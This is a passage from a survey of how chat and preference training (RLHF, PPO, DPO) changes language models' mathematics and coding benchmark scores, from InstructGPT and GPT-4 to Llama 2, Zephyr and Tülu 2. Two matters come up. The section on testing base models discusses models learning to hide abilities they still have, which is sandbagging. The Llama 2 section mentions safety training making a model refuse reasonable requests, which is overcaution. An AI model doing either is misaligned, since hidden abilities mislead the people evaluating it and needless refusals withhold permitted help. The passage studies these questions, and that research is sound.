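Plain PPO scored below GPT-3 in every row, by as much as 20.6 points on SQuAD. HellaSwag, SQuAD and DROP each have about 10,000 questions, so chance cannot explain losses this large. Ouyang and colleagues call such a loss an alignment tax, meaning ability that a model loses when it is trained to follow instructions. Mixing pretraining text into the training, a variant called PPO-ptx, removed most of the loss when the prompt contained examples. In that setting, PPO-ptx scored 2.9 points above GPT-3 on HellaSwag, matched it on SQuAD, and scored 1.9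 points below it on DROP and 3.2 below it on translation.

Ouyang and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, a heavier penalty for drifting from the starting checkpoint. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, even raising the penalty β to 100 times its default did not undo the losses, and the reward fell sharply. When they trained the 1.3B PPO-ptx model for twice as long, its scores on DROP and SQuAD started above GPT-3's and finished slightly below them.

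The PPO runs did not start from the model in the SFT column, so the difference between the SFT and PPO columns does not measure the change from PPO training alone. The SFT model in the table was trained on the written answers for 16 epochs. Ouyang and colleagues started the PPO runs from models trained on them for two epochs, with 10 percent pretraining text mixed in. This does not affect the total change from GPT-3 to either PPO model.

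Part of the loss on DROP may come from the form of the answers. Without examples in the prompt, SFT cut the score from 27.5 to 15.8, and neither version of PPO restored it. With examples, the same SFT model scored slightly higher than GPT-3, so it could still work out the answers. F1 penalizes extra words, so a model that has learned to reply in full sentences would lose points even when its answers are right. For example, if the reference answer is "25 to 44", the reply "The second largest age group was 25 to 44" gets a plain word-overlap F1 of only 0.5. GSM8K is less affected because testers usually extract only the final number.

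The same set of results has identical figures for two different summarization tests in all 12 columns, so at least one test's figures must be a copying error. The rows above have no such duplication.

### Anthropic's assistants

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested Anthropic's models on HumanEval with and without RLHF. They plotted the results but gave no scores by model size in the text. They reported no GSM8K or MATH scores.

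To produce the preference data, crowdworkers talked with a model about any topic they liked and picked the better of two replies at each turn. In a separate set of conversations, they tried to provoke harmful replies, to help train the model to avoid them. Nobody asked the workers to test coding, and Bai and colleagues think most of them had little expertise in it, so the data contain almost no code. HumanEval scores therefore show how RLHF on ordinary conversation affects a skill that rarely comes up in those conversations.

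The "before" models were base models that Anthropic had fine-tuned on Python code from GitHub. Bai and colleagues then applied their usual RLHF to them. The models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times the size of the last. RLHF lowered pass@1 for the small models and raised it for the large ones. Bai and colleagues left out the 3-billion-parameter model because its RLHF training was unstable. Its neighbours differ in size by about 16-fold, so it is hard to say at what size the losses turned into gains.

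RLHF tends to make a model's answers more alike, and Bai and colleagues worried that this would make the comparison depend on the sampling settings. For the 52B model, they tried ten combinations of temperature and a second sampling setting, and kept the best result for each checkpoint at each number of attempts. The RLHF model scored higher at every number of attempts from 1 to 100. Cobbe and colleagues saw answers become more alike in fine-tuning on GSM8K, but this narrowing did not hurt the RLHF model's scores here.

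The gains were modest, though, and other results suggest that they did not come from better programming. Putting a couple of code examples in the prompt of the model without RLHF raised its score slightly more than RLHF did. When Bai and colleagues put buggy code in the prompt, which usually makes a model write worse code, the RLHF models did no better than the checkpoints they started from. Bai and colleagues presume that RLHF helped by improving the model's general ability to follow instructions. The gains could also be due to chance, since a few points on HumanEval amount to a handful of problems.

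Bai and colleagues found the same pattern by size on tests of knowledge and common sense. Without examples in the prompt, RLHF hurt the small models and helped those with 13 and 52 billion parameters. With examples, the large models did about as well as before. They conclude that for large models the answer to whether alignment training compromises ability is "an almost-categorical no", and warn that research on small models alone could lead to the opposite conclusion. Size itself may not be the cause, because the conversations came mostly from 52B models and may have suited the large models better than the small ones.

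Ouyang and colleagues found that plain PPO lowered the 175B GPT-3's HellaSwag score by 3 to 4 points, while RLHF raised the scores of Anthropic's two largest models on the same benchmark. Model size does not explain the losses, since GPT-3 is more than three times as large as Anthropic's largest model. The training differed in several ways. OpenAI included an SFT stage and Anthropic did not, and OpenAI's reward models had at most 6 billion parameters, while Anthropic's had up to 52 billion. Neither team ran an experiment to separate the effects of these differences.

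### GPT-3.5

GPT-3.5 is a series of models that OpenAI sold access to in 2022 and 2023, and several of them correspond to stages of training. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compares six GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models on 21 datasets. The datasets test language understanding, such as judging the sentiment of a review or labelling parts of speech, and none tests mathematics or code. The paper also describes how the models were developed from one another, based on OpenAI's documentation, and this helps in interpreting scores from other sources.

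| Model | How OpenAI trained it |
|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | On ordinary text and billions of lines of public source code; the starting point of the series |
| text-davinci-002 | From code-davinci-002, by SFT on answers that people wrote and on model answers that people rated 7 out of 7 |
| text-davinci-003 | From text-davinci-002, with PPO and reward models trained on human comparisons |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | From text-davinci-003, adapted for chat and sold at a tenth of the price |

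code-davinci-002 is only an approximate base model for gpt-3.5-turbo, so subtracting its score from that of gpt-3.5-turbo gives only a rough estimate of the effect of chat training. OpenAI released code-davinci-002 as a tool for writing code, the strongest in its Codex line, and did not document how its training differed from GPT-3's, which is why Ye and colleagues draw the link between the two series as a dashed line. The large share of code in its training makes it an unusual base for a general assistant and may have raised its mathematics and coding scores.

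Ye and colleagues suspect that gpt-3.5-turbo is a smaller model than text-davinci-003, which would fit its lower price. If so, a lower score for gpt-3.5-turbo might be due to its size rather than its chat training. The SFT stage uses the model answers that people rated highest as well as written answers, so it also reflects people's preferences.

Ye and colleagues found that the later stages brought little improvement in language understanding. The SFT model, text-davinci-002, beat code-davinci-002 on two of the nine kinds of task and did about as well or worse on the others, especially with examples in the prompt. PPO added nothing on most tasks and lowered scores on two. On a set of laptop reviews, with three examples in the prompt, code-davinci-002 judged the sentiment correctly 97 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for text-davinci-002, 86 percent for text-davinci-003 and 90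 percent for gpt-3.5-turbo.

Ye and colleagues tested code-davinci-002 on 100 examples per dataset, text-davinci-002 on up to 1,000, and the two later models on every example. At 80 percent accuracy, 100 examples give a standard error of 4 points, so many of the smaller differences from code-davinci-002 could be due to chance. The 12-point drop on laptop reviews is too large for that, but it is one of the largest and comes from a task that has little in common with solving equations.

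As of May 2023, *Chain-of-Thought Hub*, a project that collects scores on reasoning tests, placed LLaMA 65B close to code-davinci-002. It concluded that further development such as RLHF could bring LLaMA close to gpt-3.5-turbo. This treats the two OpenAI models as the same system before and after RLHF. But they are separated by an SFT stage, a PPO stage, further chat training and perhaps a change of size, so the gap between their scores does not measure the effect of RLHF. In Wang and colleagues' tests, SFT alone raised LLaMA 65B's GSM8K score by 9 points.

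OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists scores of 57.1 percent on GSM8K and 48.1 percent on HumanEval for "GPT-3.5", but the table does not name a checkpoint. OpenAI used a standard ChatGPT model for the exam results but may have used a different model for GSM8K and HumanEval. It is therefore unclear whether the two scores were measured before or after chat training.

### GPT-4

GPT-4 is the only model in this group with published scores on mathematics questions for both its base and chat checkpoints. OpenAI gave both checkpoints the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams. It published no such comparison for GSM8K, MATH or HumanEval.

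The test protocol was nearly the same for both checkpoints: each saw worked examples from a similar exam, wrote an explanation for each question and then chose a letter. The table adds the number of questions, which OpenAI lists elsewhere in its report, and uses it to convert the percentages into the change in the number of right answers.

| Exam (multiple choice) | Questions | Base, % | After RLHF, % | Change in right answers |
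|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus BC | 45 | 66.7 | 57.8 | −4 |
| AP Statistics | 40 | 60.0 | 62.5 | +1 |
| SAT Math | 58 | 91.4 | 86.2 | −3 |
| GRE Quantitative | 40 | 57.5 | 67.5 | +4 |
| AMC 10 | 25 | 28.0 | 24.0 | −1 |
| AMC 12 | 25 | 20.0 | 32.0 | +3 |
| AP Physics 2 | 45 | 62.2 | 71.1 | +4 |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 58.3 | 71.7 | +8 |
| USNCO chemistry, local section | 60 | 51.7 | 63.3 | +7 |
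| AP Biology | 60 | 98.3 | 96.7 | −1 |
| AP Environmental Science | 80 | 72.5 | 67.5 | −4 |
| AP Psychology | 100 | 98.0 | 96.0 | −2 |
| AP Macroeconomics | 30 | 83.3 | 76.7 | −2 |
| AP Microeconomics | 30 | 90.0 | 76.7 | −4 |
| AP Art History | 80 | 72.5 | 66.2 | −5 |
| AP US Government | 55 | 85.5 | 83.6 | −1 |
| AP US History | 55 | 89.1 | 87.3 | −1 |
| AP World History | 55 | 94.5 | 98.2 | +2 |
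| AP English Language | 45 | 55.6 | 51.1 | −2 |
| AP English Literature | 55 | 63.6 | 69.1 | +3 |
| SAT Reading | 52 | 92.3 | 90.4 | −1 |
| SAT Writing | 44 | 90.9 | 84.1 | −3 |
| GRE Verbal | 40 | 87.5 | 90.0 | +1 |
| LSAT | 100 | 67.0 | 72.0 | +5 |
| MKSAP (medicine) | 1,080 | 77.9 | 74.7 | −34 |
| Introductory Sommelier | 296 | 90.5 | 92.2 | +5 |
| Certified Sommelier | 298 | 83.2 | 86.2 | +9 |
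| Advanced Sommelier | 385 | 74.8 | 77.1 | +9 |
| Average of the 28 exams | | 73.7 | 74.0 | |

OpenAI concludes that RLHF did not substantially change the base model's ability. OpenAI's average gives the 25 questions of a school mathematics contest as much weight as 1,080 medical questions, but the conclusion also holds when every question counts equally. By that count, the chat model got 7 fewer right out of 3,338, a drop of 0.2 percentage points.

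People who argue that RLHF harmed GPT-4's mathematics cite AP Calculus BC, on which the score fell by 8.9 points, or 4 questions out of 45. By the rule of thumb for paired scores, a fall would have to be at least 7 questions to be distinguishable from chance. Across the six mathematics exams at the top of the table, the base and chat models each got 142 of 233 questions right. This is good evidence against a large loss in mathematics, but a test with 233 questions could easily miss a change of 5 points.

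Only two of the 28 changes, the gain in AP Chemistry and the loss in MKSAP, exceed the paired threshold. With 28 exams, one or two changes of that size would be likely even if RLHF had no effect.

OpenAI seems to have given both checkpoints the text of the questions without the images. The GRE score of 67.5 percent converts to 157 on the exam's scale, which matches the score OpenAI lists for GPT-4 without vision. The version with vision scored 163. Where a question had a picture, the prompt contained only a placeholder. OpenAI mentions that GPT-4 often failed AP Statistics questions by replying that it could not determine the answer without the graph. If RLHF made the model more likely to say this, it would miss questions that the base model might get right by guessing. This could lower the chat model's score without any loss of mathematical ability, although OpenAI did not report how often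 each checkpoint gave this reply.

OpenAI left the free-response parts of the exams, such as written calculus solutions, out of the comparison. It explains that it sampled those answers by giving the model a simple instruction, which probably favours a model that has learned to follow instructions, so it could not compare the two checkpoints fairly. GSM8K and HumanEval raise the same difficulty because the model has to produce an answer rather than choose one.

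GPT-4's published scores on GSM8K (92.0 percent) and HumanEval (67.0 percent) are for the base model. OpenAI states in a note to another table of the same scores that it ran these tests without RLHF. The public used a chat-trained version of GPT-4 in ChatGPT, so these scores are not directly comparable with those of other companies' chat models. OpenAI's table of standard tests has no MATH score for GPT-4.

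OpenAI mixed part of the GSM8K and MATH training sets into GPT-4's pretraining data, and recommends treating the GSM8K score as something between a result on unfamiliar problems and a result after training for the test. GPT-4's GSM8K prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, while the entry for GPT-3.5 lists only five examples, so the prompts may explain part of the 35-point gap between the two models. OpenAI estimates that about 25 percent of the HumanEval problems appeared in the pretraining data, but this had little effect on the score, since GPT-4 did almost as well on the others (65.6 percent).

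RLHF did change how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy. On a set of multiple-choice questions, the base model's confidence in an answer matched how often it was right, but the match was much worse after post-training. The chat model could therefore answer as many questions correctly as the base model, while its confidence was a less reliable sign of which answers to trust.

### Whether developers should test base models

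No closed model released in 2025 or 2026 appears to have an equivalent of the GPT-4 exam table, although it is hard to be certain across so many releases. Only the developer of a closed model can compare its scores before and after chat training.

Some AI safety researchers argue that developers should test the base model as well as the finished one because RLHF can teach a model not to show an ability it still has. Suppose a trainer rewards a chess program for close games and penalizes it for winning. The program needs real skill to keep the game close, but it will always find a way to lose, so its rating will be low. A test before the training would reveal the difference. On this view, GPT-4's lower calculus score might mean that RLHF hid an ability that the right prompt could recover, though four questions are very weak evidence for that.

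Others reply that developers want their models to do well at mathematics and code, so preference training is unlikely to teach a model to hide those skills. Hiding is a more serious worry for skills such as helping with a cyberattack, where developers train models to refuse. A base model is also a poor way to measure those skills, because it often does badly on long, open-ended tasks even with many examples in the prompt. A low score may mean only that the prompt failed to draw the skill out. These critics prefer to test a version fine-tuned to be as helpful as possible, with no training to refuse.

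The two sides disagree partly because they want to measure different things. A version trained only to be helpful is probably the better test of the most a model can do. But that version has also been post-trained, so measuring the effect of post-training requires the base model's score. GPT-4's exam results show that a developer can test the base and post-trained models under reasonably equal conditions, at least on multiple-choice questions.

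A base model's score may also help to predict what further training can achieve. Bansal and colleagues found that base checkpoints with higher pass@k on the GSM8K and MATH test problems also had higher pass@k after reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward. They suggest that developers could measure base pass@k, which takes little compute, to estimate whether reinforcement learning will be worthwhile. However, the checkpoints came from successive points in pretraining, and longer pretraining could have raised both scores, so the relationship might be weaker among finished base models from different developers.

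## Llama 2 and Llama 2-Chat

Meta released the weights of both its Llama 2 base models and Llama 2-Chat, the chat models it made from them. Outsiders can therefore test the same model before and after chat training, which they cannot do with InstructGPT or GPT-4. The released models have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Meta also trained a 34B version but held it back because there had not been time to test it enough for harmful behaviour.

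### How Meta trained Llama 2-Chat

Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, describe SFT followed by rejection sampling and PPO. They began SFT with public instruction data from the Flan project, which is also the source of the worked solutions in the Tülu mixtures. They then found that fewer, carefully written answers worked better than millions of third-party examples. They set the third-party examples aside and stopped collecting written answers at 27,540.

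For the preference data, annotators wrote a prompt, read two answers from different versions of the model, chose one and recorded how much better it was. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, some about helpfulness and some about safety, and trained one reward model for each. The loss for a pair is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)-m\big)$$

where r is the reward model's score, y_c the preferred answer, y_r the rejected one, and m a margin that is larger when the annotator had a stronger preference. The helpfulness model agreed with the annotators on 63.2 percent of held-out helpfulness pairs, and on 80.7 percent of those in which they had marked one answer as significantly better. Guessing would give 50 percent.

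In rejection sampling, the model writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the model trains on that answer as if a person had written it. Meta repeated this over successive versions and later added PPO on top. Only the 70B model wrote the answers for rejection sampling, and the smaller models trained on its best ones. The PPO reward for an answer y to a prompt x combined the safety score R_s and the helpfulness score R_h:

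$$R_c(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_s(x,y)&\text{if } x \text{ carries a safety tag or } R_s(x,y)<0.15\\R_h(x,y)&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A solution to a word problem would normally get the helpfulness score.

During this process, Touvron and colleagues read the model's poems and noticed that the third version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming lines. They fixed this by adding the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data. They report no similar check on arithmetic or code.

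### Mathematics and code in Meta's report

The report gives these scores for the base models:

| Llama 2 base | GSM8K, 8 examples | MATH, 4 examples | HumanEval pass@1 | HumanEval pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 14.6 | 2.5 | 12.8 | 45.6 |
| 13B | 28.7 | 3.9 | 18.3 | 60.2 |
| 34B | 42.2 | 6.2 | 22.6 | 77.2 |
| 70B | 56.8 | 13.5 | 29.9 | 89.0 |

The report's summary table is less reliable because its mathematics column, which should average the GSM8K and MATH scores, repeats the GSM8K score for the 7B and 13B models. As a result, the 13B model appears to beat the 34B model, 28.7 to 24.2.

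Touvron and colleagues give no GSM8K, MATH or HumanEval score for Llama 2-Chat at any size, so their results do not show whether chat training raised or lowered these scores. The chat model's only mathematics scores come from an experiment in which it could use a calculator. It scored 67.1 percent on ASDiv, 69.2 percent on SVAMP and 82.4 percent on MAWPS, three other sets of mathematics problems. The table of results does not state the model's size or include the Llama 2 base model, and the calculator would hide any loss of skill at arithmetic.

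It is unclear how much mathematics and code the preference data contained, because the published statistics count comparisons, conversation turns and tokens but don't break them down by subject. Annotators started with simple prompts and moved on to harder ones meant to teach new skills, which could have included calculation. The helpfulness reward model was also trained partly on public data, including comparisons from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that covers programming and mathematics, so its training data probably included some technical material.

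Meta's human evaluation used about 4,000 prompts. Touvron and colleagues list as a limitation that none of them involved coding or reasoning, although one of their example helpfulness prompts is labelled as mathematical reasoning and asks the model to explain why removing 35 percent of 60 jelly beans leaves 39. Even if the set includes a few such prompts, the evaluation barely tests mathematics. People judged the 70B chat model at least as good as ChatGPT on about two thirds of prompts, but this does not show that it calculates as well.

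### Outside tests and the 13B score

Ivison and colleagues tested the base and chat models with the same prompts and scoring rules. The table also includes MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Test, base → chat | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 12.0 → 12.0 | 25.0 → 9.0 | 55.5 → 59.0 |
| HumanEval pass@10 | 26.8 → 24.0 | 32.5 → 33.1 | 60.1 → 52.1 |
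| MMLU | 41.8 → 46.8 | 52.0 → 53.2 | 64.5 → 60.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 39.3 → 25.6 | 48.9 → 40.3 | 66.0 → 49.0 |

Their GSM8K scores for the base models are 1 to 4 points below Meta's, a difference within the sampling error of a test that apparently used 200 problems.

The chat scores have less independent support. *MathChat* (2024), a test of mathematical conversations over several turns, gives Llama 2-Chat an overall score of 0.424 on a scale up to 1. Two models specialized in mathematics, DeepSeek-Math and InternLM2-Math, scored 0.452 and 0.617. This is consistent with Llama 2-Chat being weak at mathematics, but the score mixes accuracy with grades for open-ended answers and there is no base model to compare it with, so it does not confirm any of the GSM8K changes.

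On GSM8K, the 13B chat model solved 6 fewer problems out of 200 than the 7B one, a gap that could easily be chance. The 13B model's drop from 50 correct answers to 18 after chat training is more puzzling, since the 7B model stayed at 24. That drop of 16 percentage points is more than four standard errors, even by the stricter unpaired method. The 70B model gained 7 problems, too few to distinguish from no change.

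On HumanEval, only the 70B model's loss of 8.0 points is large enough to consider, and it slightly exceeds the paired threshold of about 7.6 points but not the unpaired one of 10.7. The loss may also reflect less varied answers rather than worse programming. Touvron and colleagues found that RLHF made repeated answers to factual questions more alike, even at high temperatures. When drawing 10 to 100 samples, they got the highest-scoring answers from the RLHF model at temperatures of 1.2 to 1.3, whereas Ivison and colleagues drew their ten attempts at 0.8. A pass@1 score for the chat model would help distinguish the two explanations, but neither team reports one.

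### Answer format, refusals and missing mathematics

Answer format could explain much of the drop in the 13B model's GSM8K score after chat training. The scorer takes the last number in a response as the answer, so a chat model that correctly works out that 14 cans are left gets no credit if it then adds a friendly remark about the 6 guests. Chat models tend to add such remarks, while a base model that copies the format of eight worked examples does not.

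The other tests support the same conclusion. BIG-Bench Hard is stricter about format, because the scorer looks for the phrase "So the answer is" and otherwise compares the entire response with the correct answer. The chat models lost 9 to 17 points on it. On MMLU, where the answer is a single letter, the changes ranged from a gain of 5.0 points to a loss of 3.6. If the 70B model's 17-point loss on BIG-Bench Hard had come from weaker reasoning, its GSM8K score would probably have fallen too.

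MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, avoids the extraction problem because GPT-4 reads each response and grades it from 1 to 10. On its mathematics questions, the 7B, 13B and 70B chat models scored 2.40, 3.45 and 3.30, so the 13B model was not the weakest. Tülu 2, which had SFT but no preference training, scored 3.30, 3.75 and 4.70 at the same sizes. The gap between the chat models and Tülu 2 was smallest at 13B, whereas on GSM8K it was widest at that size, at 37 points. Each MT-Bench figure averages only 20 responses, so regrading a single answer from 1 to 10 would move it by 0.45. Still, the results suggest that the 9.0 on GSM8K understates what the 13B model can do. Running the public weights and reading the responses would test this.

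Refusals are a less likely explanation. Touvron and colleagues acknowledge that their safety training sometimes makes the model decline reasonable requests. Their examples are harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about a dessert called "sex in a pan", and few school word problems contain such words. All three sizes scored 0.0 on a test of toxic output, so safety training seems to have been equally effective at each, yet only the 13B model lost accuracy on GSM8K. Ivison and colleagues did not count refusals, so a few may have contributed.

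A shortage of mathematics in the training data could explain why chat training did not raise GSM8K scores, but not why they fell at only one size. The 7B and 13B models trained on answers from the same 70B model and had the same PPO penalty for drifting from their starting point. Code Llama - Instruct took most of its general data from the Llama 2-Chat project, and its 13B version rose from 22.0 to 23.0 on the same GSM8K test. It had no PPO stage, so PPO could still have lowered the 13B Llama 2-Chat model's score, but the shared SFT and rejection-sampling data probably did not.

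### Three recipes on the 70B base

Comparing chat models that different teams built from the same Llama 2 70B base makes the effect of the data easier to see. The scores below all come from Ivison and colleagues. The AlpacaEval score is the percentage of 805 everyday prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to one from OpenAI's text-davinci-003.

| Model | GSM8K | HumanEval pass@10 | AlpacaEval |
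|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B base | 55.5 | 60.1 | not tested |
| Llama 2-Chat | 59.0 | 52.1 | 94.5 |
| Xwin-LM V0.1 | 65.5 | 66.1 | 95.8 |
| Tülu 2 (SFT only) | 73.0 | 68.5 | 86.6 |

Xwin-LM is a series of chat models trained on preferences from GPT-4 rather than from people. In *Xwin-LM*, Ni, Hu and colleagues (2024) started with SFT on 6,206 ShareGPT conversations with answers by GPT-4, then trained a reward model on about 240,000 pairs of answers that GPT-4 had compared. They sampled 64 answers to each of 96,277 further prompts, trained on the one with the highest reward, and finally applied DPO. They tested the models only on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, so the GSM8K and HumanEval scores in the table were measured by others.

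The 65.5 can't be reliably cited as a result of PPO, because it is unclear whether the model went through PPO. Xwin-LM's *Xwin LM 70B V0.1* (2023), the page for the model that Ivison and colleagues tested, lists rejection sampling and RLHF among the project's methods. Xwin-LM (2023) named PPO in October, but for the 7B and 13B models of version 0.2. Ni and colleagues chose DPO over PPO partly because they had found PPO hard to run on larger models. V0.1 has the same AlpacaEval score (95.8) as the 70B rejection-sampling checkpoint in their paper but a lower MT-Bench average (7.53 compared with 7.87), so the two may be different models.

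The 14-point gap on GSM8K between Llama 2-Chat and Tülu 2 is three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Xwin-LM is harder to separate from either model. It solved 13 more problems than Llama 2-Chat and 15 fewer than Tülu 2, and both gaps are close to the paired threshold. On HumanEval, Llama 2-Chat is clearly behind the other two chat models, which are 2.4 points apart. The order is different on AlpacaEval, where Tülu 2 is last. General preference training can therefore produce answers that GPT-4 strongly prefers without a matching gain in mathematics or code.

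The comparison does not isolate the effect of PPO with a general reward model, because the recipes already differ in their SFT data, and Tülu 2's included the GSM8K training problems. For Llama 2-Chat, only the total change on GSM8K is known:

$$\Delta_{\text{SFT}}+\Delta_{\text{rejection sampling}}+\Delta_{\text{PPO}}=59.0-55.5=3.5$$

If Meta's SFT data raised the score by 17.5 points, as Tülu 2's did, the two later stages together lowered it by 14. If SFT had no effect, the later stages raised it by 3.5. Meta released only the base and final chat models, so outsiders cannot tell which case is closer to the truth.

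The low scores may also reflect poor reliability more than a lack of ability. When Ni and colleagues let their reward model pick the best of 64 answers, their 7B model's AlpacaEval score rose by only 1.05 points over the later training stages, compared with 7.41 points when it had one attempt. They conclude that preference training mainly makes good answers more frequent. In mathematics, *Common 7B Language Models Already Possess Strong Math Capabilities* (2024) reports that Llama 2 7B gets 97.7 percent of GSM8K problems right at least once in 256 attempts. The model may have had some fine-tuning on mathematics first, and with so many attempts some wrong solutions will reach the right number by luck. Still, the result suggests that training had correct solutions to reinforce, if the reward could have distinguished them from incorrect ones.

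## Preference optimisation on general chat data: Zephyr, Tulu 2 and later repeats

By late 2023, teams outside the large companies could run preference optimisation using open base models, DPO and a public preference dataset called UltraFeedback. Some of them published scores from just before and just after the preference stage, which Meta did not do for Llama 2-Chat. Their preference data came from everyday assistant prompts, with no mathematics or code deliberately added, so the scores show how training on general chat preferences affects mathematics and coding when neither is a target.

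### UltraFeedback and its preference pairs

UltraFeedback contains 64,000 prompts, each with answers from four language models. GPT-4 rated every answer on qualities such as instruction-following, honesty and helpfulness. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) made DPO pairs by marking the top-rated answer as preferred and a random one of the other three as rejected. They chose the rejected answer at random, rather than always using the lowest-rated one, because this gave more variety and made the pairs harder to learn. Lambert and colleagues later made pairs for Tülu 3 in much the same way.

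The four stored answers came from other models. If the model in training already has a good way of solving a problem and none of these answers resembles it, DPO does not reinforce that solution and may make it less likely.

### Zephyr

Tunstall and colleagues at Hugging Face built the chat model Zephyr 7B from Mistral 7B, a base model from Mistral AI. For SFT, they used about 200,000 conversations from UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million dialogues written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. They filtered out the rest partly because a model trained on the whole set prefaced simple answers with remarks about having no personal experiences. They then ran DPO on UltraFeedback. They compared the stages only on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, the two chat tests that GPT-4 judges.

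| Training applied to Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO without SFT | 4.76 | 30.8 |
| SFT | 6.64 | 85.7 |
| SFT, then more SFT on the top-rated UltraFeedback answers | 6.19 | 78.5 |
| SFT, then one pass of DPO | 7.00 | 86.1 |
| SFT, then three passes of DPO (the released model) | 7.34 | 90.6 |

Adding DPO to SFT raised the AlpacaEval score by only 0.4 points after one pass through the data, although Tunstall and colleagues describe the gain as large on both tests. Each score has an uncertainty of about 1.2. The gain is clearer after three passes.

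The Zephyr paper reports no GSM8K, MATH or HumanEval scores for its checkpoints. It does report scores on four multiple-choice tests (ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU and TruthfulQA), which it describes as a useful check on whether fine-tuning had damaged the base model. But it gives these scores only for finished chat models, not for Mistral 7B or the SFT checkpoint, so readers cannot make that check. The TruthfulQA score has another problem, because Ivison and colleagues found that UltraFeedback contains prompts from that test.

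The paper's only finding on mathematics and code comes from its MT-Bench scores by subject. Zephyr matches proprietary models in several subjects but "is much worse in math and coding". This compares it with those models rather than with its own earlier checkpoints, so it is not evidence that DPO lowered Zephyr's scores.

One of the printed examples favours DPO. The problem asks for a startup's total software spending over two years if it invests $8,000 in the first and half as much in the second. The SFT checkpoint answered $16,000 without showing any steps, while the DPO model worked through both years and reached the correct $12,000. When asked about a third year at half the second year's amount, the DPO model correctly gave $2,000 but put the three-year total at $12,000 instead of $14,000. Tunstall and colleagues say they cherry-picked the example, so it shows nothing about average accuracy.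 The DPO model's first answer ends by repeating the yearly amounts in brackets, so a scorer that takes the last number in a response would mark it wrong.

Ivison and colleagues tested the released Zephyr model with that last-number rule and eight worked examples. It scored 28.0 on GSM8K and 54.3 on HumanEval at pass@10. They did not test Mistral 7B, so these scores have no matching "before" score, and one from another source would be comparable only under the same test protocol. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which later included GSM8K, is a better source for comparing Zephyr with Mistral 7B because it tests base and chat models the same way. Its scores are not comparable with the 28.0.

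The retest allows a comparison with the SFT-only Tülu 2 7B, which scored 34.0 on GSM8K and 36.9 on HumanEval. Zephyr scored 6 points lower on GSM8K, but that gap is too small to be conclusive on apparently 200 problems, and Tülu 2 had trained on the GSM8K training set. Zephyr scored 17 points higher on HumanEval, which is well beyond chance, but the two models have different base models and SFT data, so the gap does not show the effect of DPO.

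### Tülu 2+DPO

Ivison and colleagues applied Zephyr's DPO recipe to their own SFT checkpoints at three sizes, with the same UltraFeedback pairs, three passes over the data and the same low learning rate. They tested the models in the same way before and after DPO, so the differences in score come from the DPO stage.

| Size | GSM8K, SFT → DPO | Change | HumanEval pass@10, SFT → DPO | Change | AlpacaEval, SFT → DPO |
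|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 34.0 → 34.5 | +0.5 | 36.9 → 40.0 | +3.1 | 73.9 → 85.1 |
| 13B | 46.0 → 49.5 | +3.5 | 49.0 → 48.9 | −0.1 | 78.9 → 89.5 |
| 70B | 73.0 → 71.5 | −1.5 | 68.5 → 68.9 | +0.4 | 86.6 → 95.1 |

The GSM8K scores appear to be based on 200 problems. If so, DPO changed the number of correct answers by +1, +7 and −3. Even under the more lenient paired rule, a change would have to be 6 to 7 points on GSM8K and 7 to 8 on HumanEval to be distinguishable from chance. The largest of the six changes is about half that size.

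Averaged over the three model sizes, the change on GSM8K is +0.8 points, with a margin of error of about 3.8 if the three results are independent. An average loss of more than about 3 points is unlikely, but a loss of 1 or 2 points would be too small to detect. Ivison and colleagues conclude that DPO did not significantly change the models' abilities, which is fair for mathematics and code at this precision. AlpacaEval scores rose by 8.5 to 11.2 points over the same stage.

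The exception was TydiQA, a multilingual test of answering questions about passages, where scores fell by 1.9 points at 7B, 13.5 at 13B and 17.8 at 70B. Ivison and colleagues blame the lack of other languages in the training data. Longer answers may also have contributed, because TydiQA uses F1, which penalizes extra words. DPO made the models' AlpacaEval answers 15, 37 and 40 percent longer at the same three sizes, so both the added length and the TydiQA losses grew with model size.

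### Gains and losses on Llama 3

Later experiments on Meta's Llama 3 found much larger changes, in both directions. *SimPO* (2024), by Meng, Xia and Chen, introduces a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. Its objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\pi_\theta(y_c|x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\pi_\theta(y_r|x)-\gamma\right)\right]$$

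where |y| is the length of an answer in tokens. Training raises the average log-probability per token of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one, and the margin γ demands a larger gap between them. When Meng, Xia and Chen tested models trained with SimPO, DPO and other methods, they found that mathematics scores fell and that GSM8K varied more between methods than any other test.

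Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Triple Preference Optimization*, reprint the *SimPO* paper's GSM8K scores for Llama 3 Instruct, Meta's finished chat model. They also ran experiments from weaker starting points. They fine-tuned a pretrained Llama 3 model on the best UltraFeedback answers to between 5,000 and 40,000 prompts, then applied each preference method to pairs made from the remaining answers. The GSM8K scores cover all 1,319 problems, with five worked examples in the prompt.

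| Starting checkpoint | Before | After DPO | After SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on 5,000 answers | 28.5 | 32.9 | 32.7 |
| SFT on 10,000 answers | 27.7 | 36.7 | 35.1 |
| SFT on 20,000 answers | 20.3 | 48.0 | 45.0 |
| SFT on 40,000 answers | 39.2 | 45.1 | 45.1 |
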